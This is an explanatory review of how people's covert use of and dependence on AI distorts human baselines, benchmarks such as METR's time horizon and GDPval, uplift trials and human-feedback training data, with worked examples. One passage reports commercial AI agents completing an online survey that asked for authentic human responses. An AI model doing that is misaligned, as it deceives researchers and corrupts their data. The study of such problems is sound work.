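# How human dependence on AI affects human baselines, AI evaluation and training feedback

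## What human baselines measure and how dependence on AI can change them

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers use as a reference point for judging an AI system. It may be a test score, the time a piece of work takes, or a panel's verdict on whose work is better. Developers also train AI systems partly on people's judgments of answers, known as human feedback. Both practices assume that people hand in their own work. Generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, code or images on request, has weakened that assumption. People may covertly use AI while researchers measure them, refuse to work without it, or have lost (or never gained) the skill the baseline should measure.

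### Why AI results need a human reference

A percentage on a test means little by itself, since 80% may be trivial or extraordinary depending on the questions. Human performance provides a scale for interpreting the score. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the comparison also helps to show when AI can automate work that people do, and it informs policymakers and the public about risks, because everyone has some intuition about what humans can and cannot do.

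GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a typical case. In late 2023, experts with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 65% on it, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they identified themselves, while the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024, and describes AI as advancing against "a human baseline that does not improve at all". The 2023 expert score is fixed, but if researchers measured a new baseline in 2026, it could be higher or lower.

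Some comparisons use time instead of a score. The research organisation METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks that take from seconds to many hours. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks about eight times and estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates this "time horizon" at about 110 minutes for o3. Other comparisons use human judgments. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals graded work from 44 occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. They rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Professionals both produced the human work and graded the results, so their use of AI could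 alter the comparison in either role.

### How researchers collect and report baselines

Human baselines had weaknesses even before AI use among participants became a concern. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from measurement theory and the AI evaluation literature, then applied it to 115 human baselines for foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although researchers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. The two main faults given in the paper's lay summary are that many studies test too few people and that many in effect give people and models different tasks. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, also conclude from the review that samples are often whoever was easy to recruit and that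 studies don't report uncertainty.

Small samples and incomplete reporting make participants' AI use harder to notice and more damaging. In a baseline of ten people, two who paste the questions into a chatbot supply a fifth of the data. If the report gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, readers cannot work out how much those two could have shifted the result.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how human performance is reported in 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Of these papers, 51.5% contained no human evaluation, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

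Kang and colleagues then tested whether such details matter. They showed people 960 image-question pairs from ten existing benchmarks, with the image visible for either 80 milliseconds or as long as the person wanted, and the question shown either before or only after the image. Participants answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the image briefly and the question only afterward, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and could take their time. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people in the first condition and 6 in the second, so whether the other 7 beat people depended on details that most benchmark papers leave out. On one benchmark, V\*, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants scored at most 60.6% in any condition. This gap doesn't prove that the published score is wrong, because that score covers the full benchmark in its original format, and small details may have been impossible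 to see on the experiment's fixed-size display. But readers can't check the score from the V\* paper. Whether participants had AI help is another such detail, and it could easily matter more than viewing time where AI outperforms the participants.

### Contamination and permitted help

Human data is contaminated when, because of AI, a study records something other than the human performance or judgment it claims to measure. Whether data is contaminated therefore depends on the claim. Suppose programmers complete a task with a coding assistant. Their results are sound data on assisted performance, which is what a person achieves with a stated form of AI help. The results would be contaminated if the study presented them as unaided performance, which is what a person achieves without generative AI, though possibly with other stated tools such as a search engine. AI help that the researchers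 permit and report is not contamination.

METR has restricted AI tools in some human baselines and allowed them in others. For the HCAST tasks, it recorded participants' screens and audio and excluded attempts that involved disallowed AI tools. Participants in RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems, could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that their scores "may be biased upwards". These scores are valid measurements of engineers with 2024-era AI assistance, but they would mislead a reader who took them as measurements of unaided skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, includes an item on the resources baseline participants had, which readers need to know to distinguish the two kinds of baseline.

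There is a case for letting participants use a good deal of help. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and external tools. They also note that some modern AI systems can call on other AI systems. Applying the recommendation literally would then mean giving the human participants access to an AI as well.

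*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI use, shows that when a test allows AI, a candidate who adds nothing still scores roughly what the AI would have scored alone. A question that the AI can answer unaided therefore gives little information about the candidate. In the institute's simulations, many of the usual ways of making a task hard did not work on a current model.

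Machine-learning researchers more often use the word "contamination" for a different problem, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. A model that has already seen a question may recall the answer without working it out. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of such memorisation from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Models given only the written description of a fault can name the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's own code repositories than in others. The usual protection, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, is to keep test questions private. Leaked questions raise the model's score and covert AI use normally raises the human score, so they distort a comparison in opposite directions. Both problems can occur together, since a participant who pastes a public test question into a chatbot may get back an answer that the chatbot memorised.

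### How dependence reaches the baseline

A person depends on AI if taking it away changes how well, how long or whether they work, even without any lasting loss of ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 185 people solved a first run of 12 fraction problems with AI help while 120 others worked without it. The AI group did better at first, but once the researchers removed the AI, that group solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. A drop within one sitting may reflect lower effort or patience as much as lower skill, but either would reduce a human baseline collected at that moment.

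Dependence, and the habit of AI use that comes with it, can affect a human baseline in four ways.

| Route | What changes | Effect on the human reference | Effect on how the AI system looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed use | Participants submit AI work as their own | Usually raises it | Usually weaker |
| Selection | Which people or tasks enter the study | Raises or lowers it | Weaker or stronger |
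| Lost skill | What people can do unaided | Lowers it | Stronger |
| Changed comparison | Whether the relevant human works with AI | Usually raises it | Usually weaker |

**Undisclosed use** is AI use that the people collecting the data do not know about or have forbidden. Suppose honest participants average h, the AI averages m, and a share s of participants submit the AI's answers unchanged. The recorded human average is then (1 − s)h + sm, and the gap between the AI and the recorded humans is (1 − s)(m − h). Romero and colleagues give scores of about 70% for experts on the Diamond subset of GPQA and 85–88% for leading models. If the model scored 87% and one expert in five had copied from it, the recorded human score would have been 73.4%, and the model's lead would have shrunk from 17 points to 13.6. Copying raises the human score only when the AI is better than the person. With the 2023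 scores of 65% for experts and 39% for the AI, the same amount of copying would have lowered the human score to about 60%.

Under these assumptions, covert AI use narrows the gap between human and model scores but cannot reverse it. In practice, some participants may use a stronger model than the one being tested, and others may use AI only for questions they can't answer themselves. In either case, the recorded human score could exceed the model's even if the model would have outscored the same people working without AI.

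METR's formula shows how AI help that shortens human completion times would affect a model's estimated time horizon. Kwa and colleagues model the chance that an AI agent completes a task as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Because h and t enter the formula only as a ratio, if covert AI help had halved every human time, the estimated horizon of every model would halve too. In practice the error would vary across tasks, partly because some human times are researchers' estimates instead of measurements. METR (2026) still reported a mix of the two for its enlarged suite of about 230 tasks.

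A **selection effect** is a bias that arises because the people or tasks included in a study differ from those left out. An unaided baseline falls if the most capable professionals will not work without AI, and rises if the people who stay away are those who cannot manage alone. Selection can also happen after the data are collected. METR bases its task times only on successful human attempts, which Kwa and colleagues expect to make long tasks look shorter than they are and so understate what models can do. Selection can also be mistaken for a change in skill. The fractions experiment excluded participants who could not solve basic fraction problems, but some in the AI group may have passed that check with the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept weaker participants than the control group did, and part of its later deficit may have existed from the start.

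**Lost skill** lowers human scores and lengthens completion times, which makes the AI system look better by comparison. Whether this counts as contamination again depends on the claim being made. A study of what accountants can do unaided in 2026 should record any decline, because the decline is part of what it measures. It is a mistake to read the lower figure as a fixed human level, or to conclude from two baselines taken years apart that the AI has improved when in fact people have got worse. Skill can also improve if people learn from the AI they use. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI erodes unaided ability at all.

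The **relevant comparison can change** even when the baseline data are sound. Once most members of a profession work with AI, an employer or regulator may care more about whether a system beats a professional using the usual tools than whether it beats an unaided one. The assisted professional is generally harder to beat. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, covering 8,723 judgments in six settings. Clinicians with AI outperformed clinicians without it in all six, and the model alone outperformed both. In one melanoma setting, the model led unaided clinicians by about 0.10 and assisted clinicians by about 0.02. The evidence that it outperforms unaided clinicians is strong, but the evidence that it outperforms assisted ones is weak, because the smaller lead is less than two standard errors from zero.

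These errors won't necessarily cancel out. Covert AI use has the most effect on tasks that AI does well, while skills are most likely to fade where people have delegated the work for longest. The two may also affect different participants in the same study. Even if the average happened to be right, the spread of human scores and the ranking of tasks by difficulty could still be wrong.

### Human feedback

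The same influences affect the human judgments that developers use to train models. In outline, training from human feedback starts with a person comparing two or more of a model's answers to the same request, and the developer records which one the person prefers. The developer uses many of these records to fit a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would favour a given answer. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that receive high scores. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, and a model that imitates their preferences can grade far more answers than they could read.

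If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and enters its choice, the record looks the same as a human preference, and the reward model learns partly from the chatbot's preferences. Selection and lost skill can also affect the data. People who dislike working without AI may leave the pool of raters, and a programmer who has stopped reading code closely may miss the fault that separates two answers. A preference can't simply be too high or too low, so the likely error is a drift towards whatever the AI favours. A wrong baseline misleads the people who read the comparison, but wrong preferences have wider effects because they can shape the answers of the model that developers train on them.

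### How common AI use at work is

By mid-2026 about half of American workers used AI in their jobs. In a Gallup poll, 52% said they did so in the second quarter, with 30% using it at least a few times a week and 15% daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). A second national survey asks employed adults aged 18 to 64 specifically about generative AI. It found that 45.2% used it at work in the same quarter, up from 31.0% in the last quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The surveys ask different questions, so the difference between their figures is unsurprising.

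People can use AI without depending on it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from the same survey series that generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of total working hours in May 2026, so losing it would disrupt a small part of the week for many users. National averages also do not show how many participants in a given study use AI. Separate figures are needed for online workers, who supply much of the data for baselines and feedback.

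Uneven adoption of AI may matter more to researchers than the overall level of adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but that fewer than half of workers use it in most of them. People with the same job title and years of experience may therefore differ in whether they normally work with AI, and a researcher who recruits on those criteria alone will not know whether the participants do.

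## Undisclosed AI use while a baseline is being measured

Most evidence on covert AI use comes from online workers, who answer surveys and do small tasks for pay, usually unsupervised. Estimates of how many of them use AI range from under 1% to over 80%, in large part because researchers recruited people from different places and counted different things as AI use.

### Partial help, full delegation and spillover

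Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe three variants of "LLM pollution" in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. They use the term to mean the involvement of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in online tasks meant to measure human responses.

In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for some of the work, such as translating the instructions, improving the wording or suggesting a strategy. The effect on a baseline depends on the skill under test. A chemist who uses a chatbot to translate a chemistry question still does the chemistry unaided, but one who asks for a hint does not. The researcher usually sees only the finished answer and can't tell which happened.

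In full delegation, an AI agent, which is a language model connected to a browser, completes the study by reading the pages, clicking through the consent form and filling in the answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried three commercial agents in February 2026 on a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Told only to fill out the survey, Perplexity's agent finished in all ten attempts, Claude's in five and Gemini's in none. Gemini refused because the consent form showed that the researchers wanted authentic human responses. Rilla and colleagues treat partial mediation and full delegation as a continuum, since a person can hand over any part of a task and take back control when a bot check appears.

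Spillover is a change in people's behaviour caused by expecting AI to be present, or by having used it elsewhere, even when no AI is involved in the study. A player in a cooperation game may trust a partner less if the partner might be a chatbot. Someone writing an answer may avoid phrases that sound machine-made. As AI use spreads, participants may also come to think it acceptable in studies. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to AI changes people's wording, but present much of the rest as prediction. Spillover could raise or lower a baseline, because a person who assumes that everyone else is using AI might try harder, give up or start using it too.

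The prevalence studies below look for AI-written answers, so they can detect partial mediation and full delegation but not spillover.

### Estimates from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of undisclosed AI use about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, one dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on human summaries from an earlier study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts.

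The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at a probability cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cut-off of 98%. The study's headline range of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off. Sampling error adds uncertainty, with 95% confidence intervals that together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, because five workers' summaries involved no pasting and it labelled all five as human.

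A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. The workers did the task in July 2023 and received no instructions about AI. Three ways of estimating the prevalence of language model use from the classifier's output gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%.

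Later that month the team recruited 720 more people and gave about a ninth of them no restriction or request about AI use. Estimates of AI use in this group varied with the method. The classifier put it at 27.6%, but only 15.8% of people admitted to it, and 10.9% showed stricter signs, such as an implausibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page.

Both studies used summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so AI use may well have been lower on other tasks at the time. The researchers also expected their figures to become outdated quickly.

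In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others, and were more similar to one another. In a baseline, keeping more keywords would raise the average human score. The similarity could make people look more uniform than they are, which would make the margin of error too small.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

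Xu and Malkin published their surveys in 2026 but recruited the 250 participants in July and August 2025. The participants, all in the United States, answered versions of the drone survey in five groups of about 50. The researchers flagged people who both copied at least ten words of survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, and people who pasted something for every open-ended question. They also flagged anyone who admitted to using AI.

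On the standard five-minute survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were flagged. The survey, pay and required approval rating were the same on both. The Prolific figure was 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The 49 Mechanical Turk participants may not have been 49 independent people, because 40.8% of them had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

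Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI. Their method could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in a word processor, and it would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. Self-reports would have been a poor substitute on Prolific, where nobody in any of the three groups admitted to using AI.

A larger sample supports the Prolific figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that they could not have typed in full, even though the researchers had taken steps to deter cheating. These answers could have come from AI or another outside source, such as a second person.

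Some higher figures measure something other than AI use in a particular study. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously AI-written, but people also copy and paste for other reasons, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of AI use. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. They may have done so in some surveys and not others, so the share who used AI in any one study could be lower.

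The lowest figures come from a search for AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a preprint from April 2026 found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, while real chatbots outperformed people on nearly all of the survey's measures, so the lead author, Andrew Gordon, suspects that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots.

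Prolific funded that study, employs Gordon and built the detection tool. The tool made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys, but the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers can't test it. The study's result is compatible with the 8–9% found on Prolific, because a person who takes one paragraph from a chatbot is not an AI agent. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which covers seven platforms, reports high variance.

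These studies suggest that somewhat under a tenth of Prolific participants secretly used AI in short surveys in mid-2025. The Mechanical Turk estimates vary too much to support a single figure, but all are high enough to make unscreened data from that platform a poor basis for a human baseline.

### Why these rates do not carry over to experts

No single rate from this research can be assumed to apply to engineers, doctors or lawyers who take part in a baseline. Xu and Malkin's estimate rose from 8% to 83.7% when only the platform changed. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates the risk as highest in text-heavy tasks and lower in studies that supervise participants or verify their identity. Expert baselines often have at least one of these safeguards.

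Other differences could make experts more likely to use AI. An eight-hour task offers many more chances to consult a chatbot than a five-minute survey. Xu and Malkin also tried a ten-minute version and flagged 2% of participants, but ten minutes is still far too short to show what happens over a working day. Many professionals also now use AI every day, and in the 2023 Prolific study, workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the task.

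Detection methods don't transfer well from surveys to programming tasks either. Pasting a long passage into a survey is unusual, but programmers routinely move code between windows. A threshold for pasted text that works for survey answers could flag honest engineers and miss someone who reads a chatbot's solution on a phone and types it in. The useful figure is the amount of AI use in the particular baseline, which only the people running it can measure.

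### How covert use changes a score

Suppose people working unaided would average 60% on a test, the AI available to them scores 90%, and 30% of participants have the AI answer the whole test. The recorded human score is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%. A developer who tests a different model and gets 65% will conclude that it scores below unaided humans, when it scores five points above them.

The ranking reverses because the participants' chatbot is stronger than the tested model. Each additional 10% of participants who delegate to it adds three points to the human score. Once more than one participant in six delegates, the conclusion about the model that scores 65% is wrong.

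Some evidence supports an effect in this direction. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the 9% of participants who submitted outsourced answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. At most, this would raise the group's average by about 0.14 standard deviations, which could change the result of a comparison between people and a model only if their scores were close.

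Covert AI use doesn't always raise scores. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood an explanation. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Such participants could raise the human score on the written part of a test and lower it on the multiple-choice part.

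### METR's time horizon and the rules for its baselines

Covert AI use can also distort comparisons based on time, such as METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues take the human time to be the geometric mean of the successful human attempts (the nth root of the product of n times, which very long attempts affect less than they do an ordinary average). Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days.

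METR set different rules for its three groups of tasks. On the HCAST tasks, which cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, it used the screen and audio recordings to enforce its ban on certain AI tools. Participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so they had a financial reason to break the rule.

Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They dropped failures, attempts at tasks outside their selection, and attempts with problems such as disallowed AI use. They don't say how many they dropped for AI use, so readers can't tell how often participants were caught breaking the rule. A screen recording would also miss a chatbot on a second device, although the audio might give some sign of it.

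The shortest tasks carry little risk of undisclosed AI use. METR's own staff did them, and each is a single step that takes one to 30 seconds, which leaves almost no time to consult anything.

METR allowed people to use AI tools on the RE-Bench research problems, which may have raised the score models needed to pass. Kwa and colleagues assign every RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours, so AI help cannot shorten it. They count a model as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. If AI access raised those people's scores, models needed a higher score than unaided engineers would have set, which would make the models look weaker. RE-Bench supplies only 7 of the 170 tasks, but they are among the longest, and there is less other evidence for tasks of that length.

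If a task takes 8 hours unaided and 2 hours with AI, and 30% of the successful attempts covertly use AI, the geometric mean of the human times is 8^0.7 × 2^0.3, or about 5.3 hours. If the same thing happened on every task, each model's estimated time horizon would be 34% too short. At a doubling time of 207 days, that equals about four months of AI progress.

The table extends both examples to other shares of participants.

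| Share who delegate | Recorded human score | Recorded human time | Progress hidden in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8.0 hours | None |
| 10% | 63% | 7.0 hours | 41 days |
| 30% | 69% | 5.3 hours | 124 days |
| 50% | 75% | 4.0 hours | 207 days |

METR uses only successful attempts, which could make the problem worse. Suppose 30% of all participants use AI covertly and 80% of them succeed, while half of the honest participants do. Covert users then account for 41% of the successful attempts, and the recorded time falls to about 4.6 hours. This matters most for long tasks, because people often succeeded on fewer than half of their attempts at them.

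If undisclosed AI use shortened all measured task times by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. If it were more common or more useful on long tasks, their measured times would fall proportionally more than those of short tasks, and AI progress would look slower than it was.

The example assumes that AI saves time, which isn't always true. The flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin connect this to METR's trial of experienced developers, which suggests that people can overestimate how much time AI saves them. If covert users are slower, they lengthen the human times and make the AI look better.

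### What GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disclose

Two prominent benchmarks of professional work report less than METR does about whether their human professionals used AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with "unaided experts" to estimate savings in time and cost. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience, passed interviews and background checks, and based the tasks on their own professional work. But the descriptions of recruitment, task creation and grading don't state whether the experts used AI to produce that work, or whether the graders could use it. The paper's AI disclosure covers only the researchers' own use of AI for literature review, language and code. OpenAI used its models to screen the experts' task submissions for errors and omissions, but left the final decisions to the experts.

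This omission means readers can't check whether the experts worked unaided, though it doesn't show that they used AI. If an expert had submitted a model's work unchanged, the graders would have been comparing one AI system with another. That would have made the tested model look better where it was weaker than a real expert and worse where it was stronger. An expert who used AI and then corrected the result would probably have set a higher standard than the expert or the AI could alone.

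GDPval's time estimates are open to the same doubt because experts reported their own times, which other professionals reviewed. The average was 404 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert who tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the work if necessary would finish 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. If the 404 minutes included some AI help and unaided work took 606 minutes, the same formula would give about 1.25, and the published figure would understate how much time AI saves.

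*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The researchers built most of the benchmark by paying freelancers for samples of past work. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the human one. The freelancers reported how long each project took and what it cost. The paper's main text doesn't mention whether the freelancers had used generative AI.

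Because the researchers bought finished work, they could not have recorded the freelancers' screens. Most projects with a known completion date were finished in the five years before the paper's publication in October 2025, so the collection may include work from both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI assistance could have affected the later projects' quality, reported times or both.

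This uncertainty mattered little when the benchmark appeared, because the best agent matched the human work on only 2.5% of projects. If an agent came close to the human standard on many more projects, there would probably be more close comparisons, and a freelancer's use of AI could change the outcome of those. Separate results for projects completed before ChatGPT's release would help to show whether freelancers' use of AI affects the outcomes, provided that the older and newer projects were similar in type and difficulty.

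## Refusal and rule-breaking in trials that need people to work without AI

An uplift study measures how access to AI changes human performance. Researchers allow AI for some people or tasks and forbid it for others, then compare the results, so someone always has to work without AI. By late 2025, this had become hard to arrange among programmers. Some refused to take part, and others took part but kept the tasks they least wanted to do without AI out of the study.

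### What the control condition has to supply

Researchers can't observe the effect of AI on one person doing one task, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Instead, they estimate an average effect by subtracting the average result without AI from the average result with it. If researchers assign AI at random, the two groups should be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in their results can be attributed to AI. The people or tasks without AI form the control condition, which shows what would have happened if nobody had used it.

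The control condition can fail in two ways. First, people who dislike working without AI may stay out of the study or withhold some of their tasks. The comparison is still fair, but only for the people and tasks that remain, and it understates AI's average effect if AI would have helped the missing ones most. Second, people assigned to the control group may use AI anyway. Their results then include some of the benefit of AI, which shrinks the gap between the groups.

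A larger sample fixes neither problem. It narrows the margin of error around an estimate that is still wrong.

A programmer may enter a task in the trial, learn that AI is forbidden for it, and never finish it. This is worse than leaving the task out from the start, because the random assignment then affects which tasks produce a result. If the abandoned tasks are the long ones, the control condition will be left with shorter tasks than the AI condition, and AI will appear to save less time than it does.

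### METR's early 2025 trial

Two trials by METR, the organisation that estimates AI time horizons, show how quickly these problems grew. For the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source software projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

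Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The ban covered generative AI but not search engines, some of which run AI in the background. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

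Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. Including the forecast matters because some tasks are simply bigger than others. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

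The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment for forecasts, the difference would have been 34%, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI tools' poor performance on projects that large. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions.

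Developers mostly followed the ban on AI. Staff examined screen recordings of 54 AI-forbidden tasks and found that developers had used AI in three (about 6%), apparently by accident in at least one case. Developers left seven AI-forbidden tasks and six AI-allowed tasks unfinished, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their tasks. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, most often because the work was too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no link to whether AI was allowed.

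The trial provided less evidence about developers who never joined. Those who rely heavily on AI might have declined because they would lose it for half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to take part again for that reason.

### The second trial and the developers who stayed out

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and a larger group. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the method and were redesigning it.

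| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

In the first estimate, AI slowed developers down, and in the later estimate for those who returned, it sped them up. But both later intervals include zero, so neither later result rules out AI having had no effect. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, so the first and second columns also cover different groups. The tools, tasks and pay had all changed too.

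According to METR (2026), the main difficulty was that more developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said in surveys that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours" if the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Others were less likely to finish a task once they learned that AI was forbidden, and one completed none of those tasks.

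The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour is another possible explanation. METR thinks that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. The interviews support the first part, because developers talked about AI when they explained which tasks they withheld. The trial can't measure how much each cause mattered, because pay fell for everyone at the same time as the tools improved. The two causes may also have interacted. A developer who does a task in 20 hours instead of 2 is paid for 18 extra hours, or $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. The old rate might have persuaded some developers to submit the tasks they withheld. METR could test this by randomly assigning developers different rates.

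METR believes the missing people and tasks make its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This is reasonable, but it assumes developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, they were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on average. They are more likely to be right about tasks they expect to take ten times as long by hand, which are the tasks they describe withholding.

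Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran AI agents, which work on their own for minutes at a time, often did something unrelated while they waited and then found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the quality of their work differed. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Since everyone knew whether AI was allowed, people who resented working without it may have worked less efficiently, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

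### How withheld tasks reduce the measured saving

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI halves the time needed for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. Because METR's equation uses logarithms, it corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the ratios of time with AI to time without. For all ten tasks, this is (0.5⁵ × 1⁵)^(1/10), or 0.71, so AI saves 29%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI helps with, seven remain. The ratio becomes (0.5² × 1⁵)^(1/7), or 0.82, and the measured saving falls to 18%, although AI's effect on each task hasn't changed.

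| AI-helped tasks withheld | Tasks left in the trial | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 9 | 27% |
| 2 | 8 | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | 18% |
| 4 | 6 | 11% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% |

The first withheld task lowers the measured saving only a little, and each further one lowers it more. METR reports that 30–50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of tasks they withheld is unknown. If four developers in ten each withheld three of their five AI-helped tasks and the other six withheld none, the measured saving across the whole group would be 26%, slightly below the true 29%. This is why METR says the bias is limited as long as only a minority of people and tasks are missing.

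That reassurance can fail when AI saves an extreme amount of time on a few tasks. If AI cuts one task in ten from 20 hours to 2 and does nothing for the other nine, the true saving is 21%. If a developer withholds that one task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

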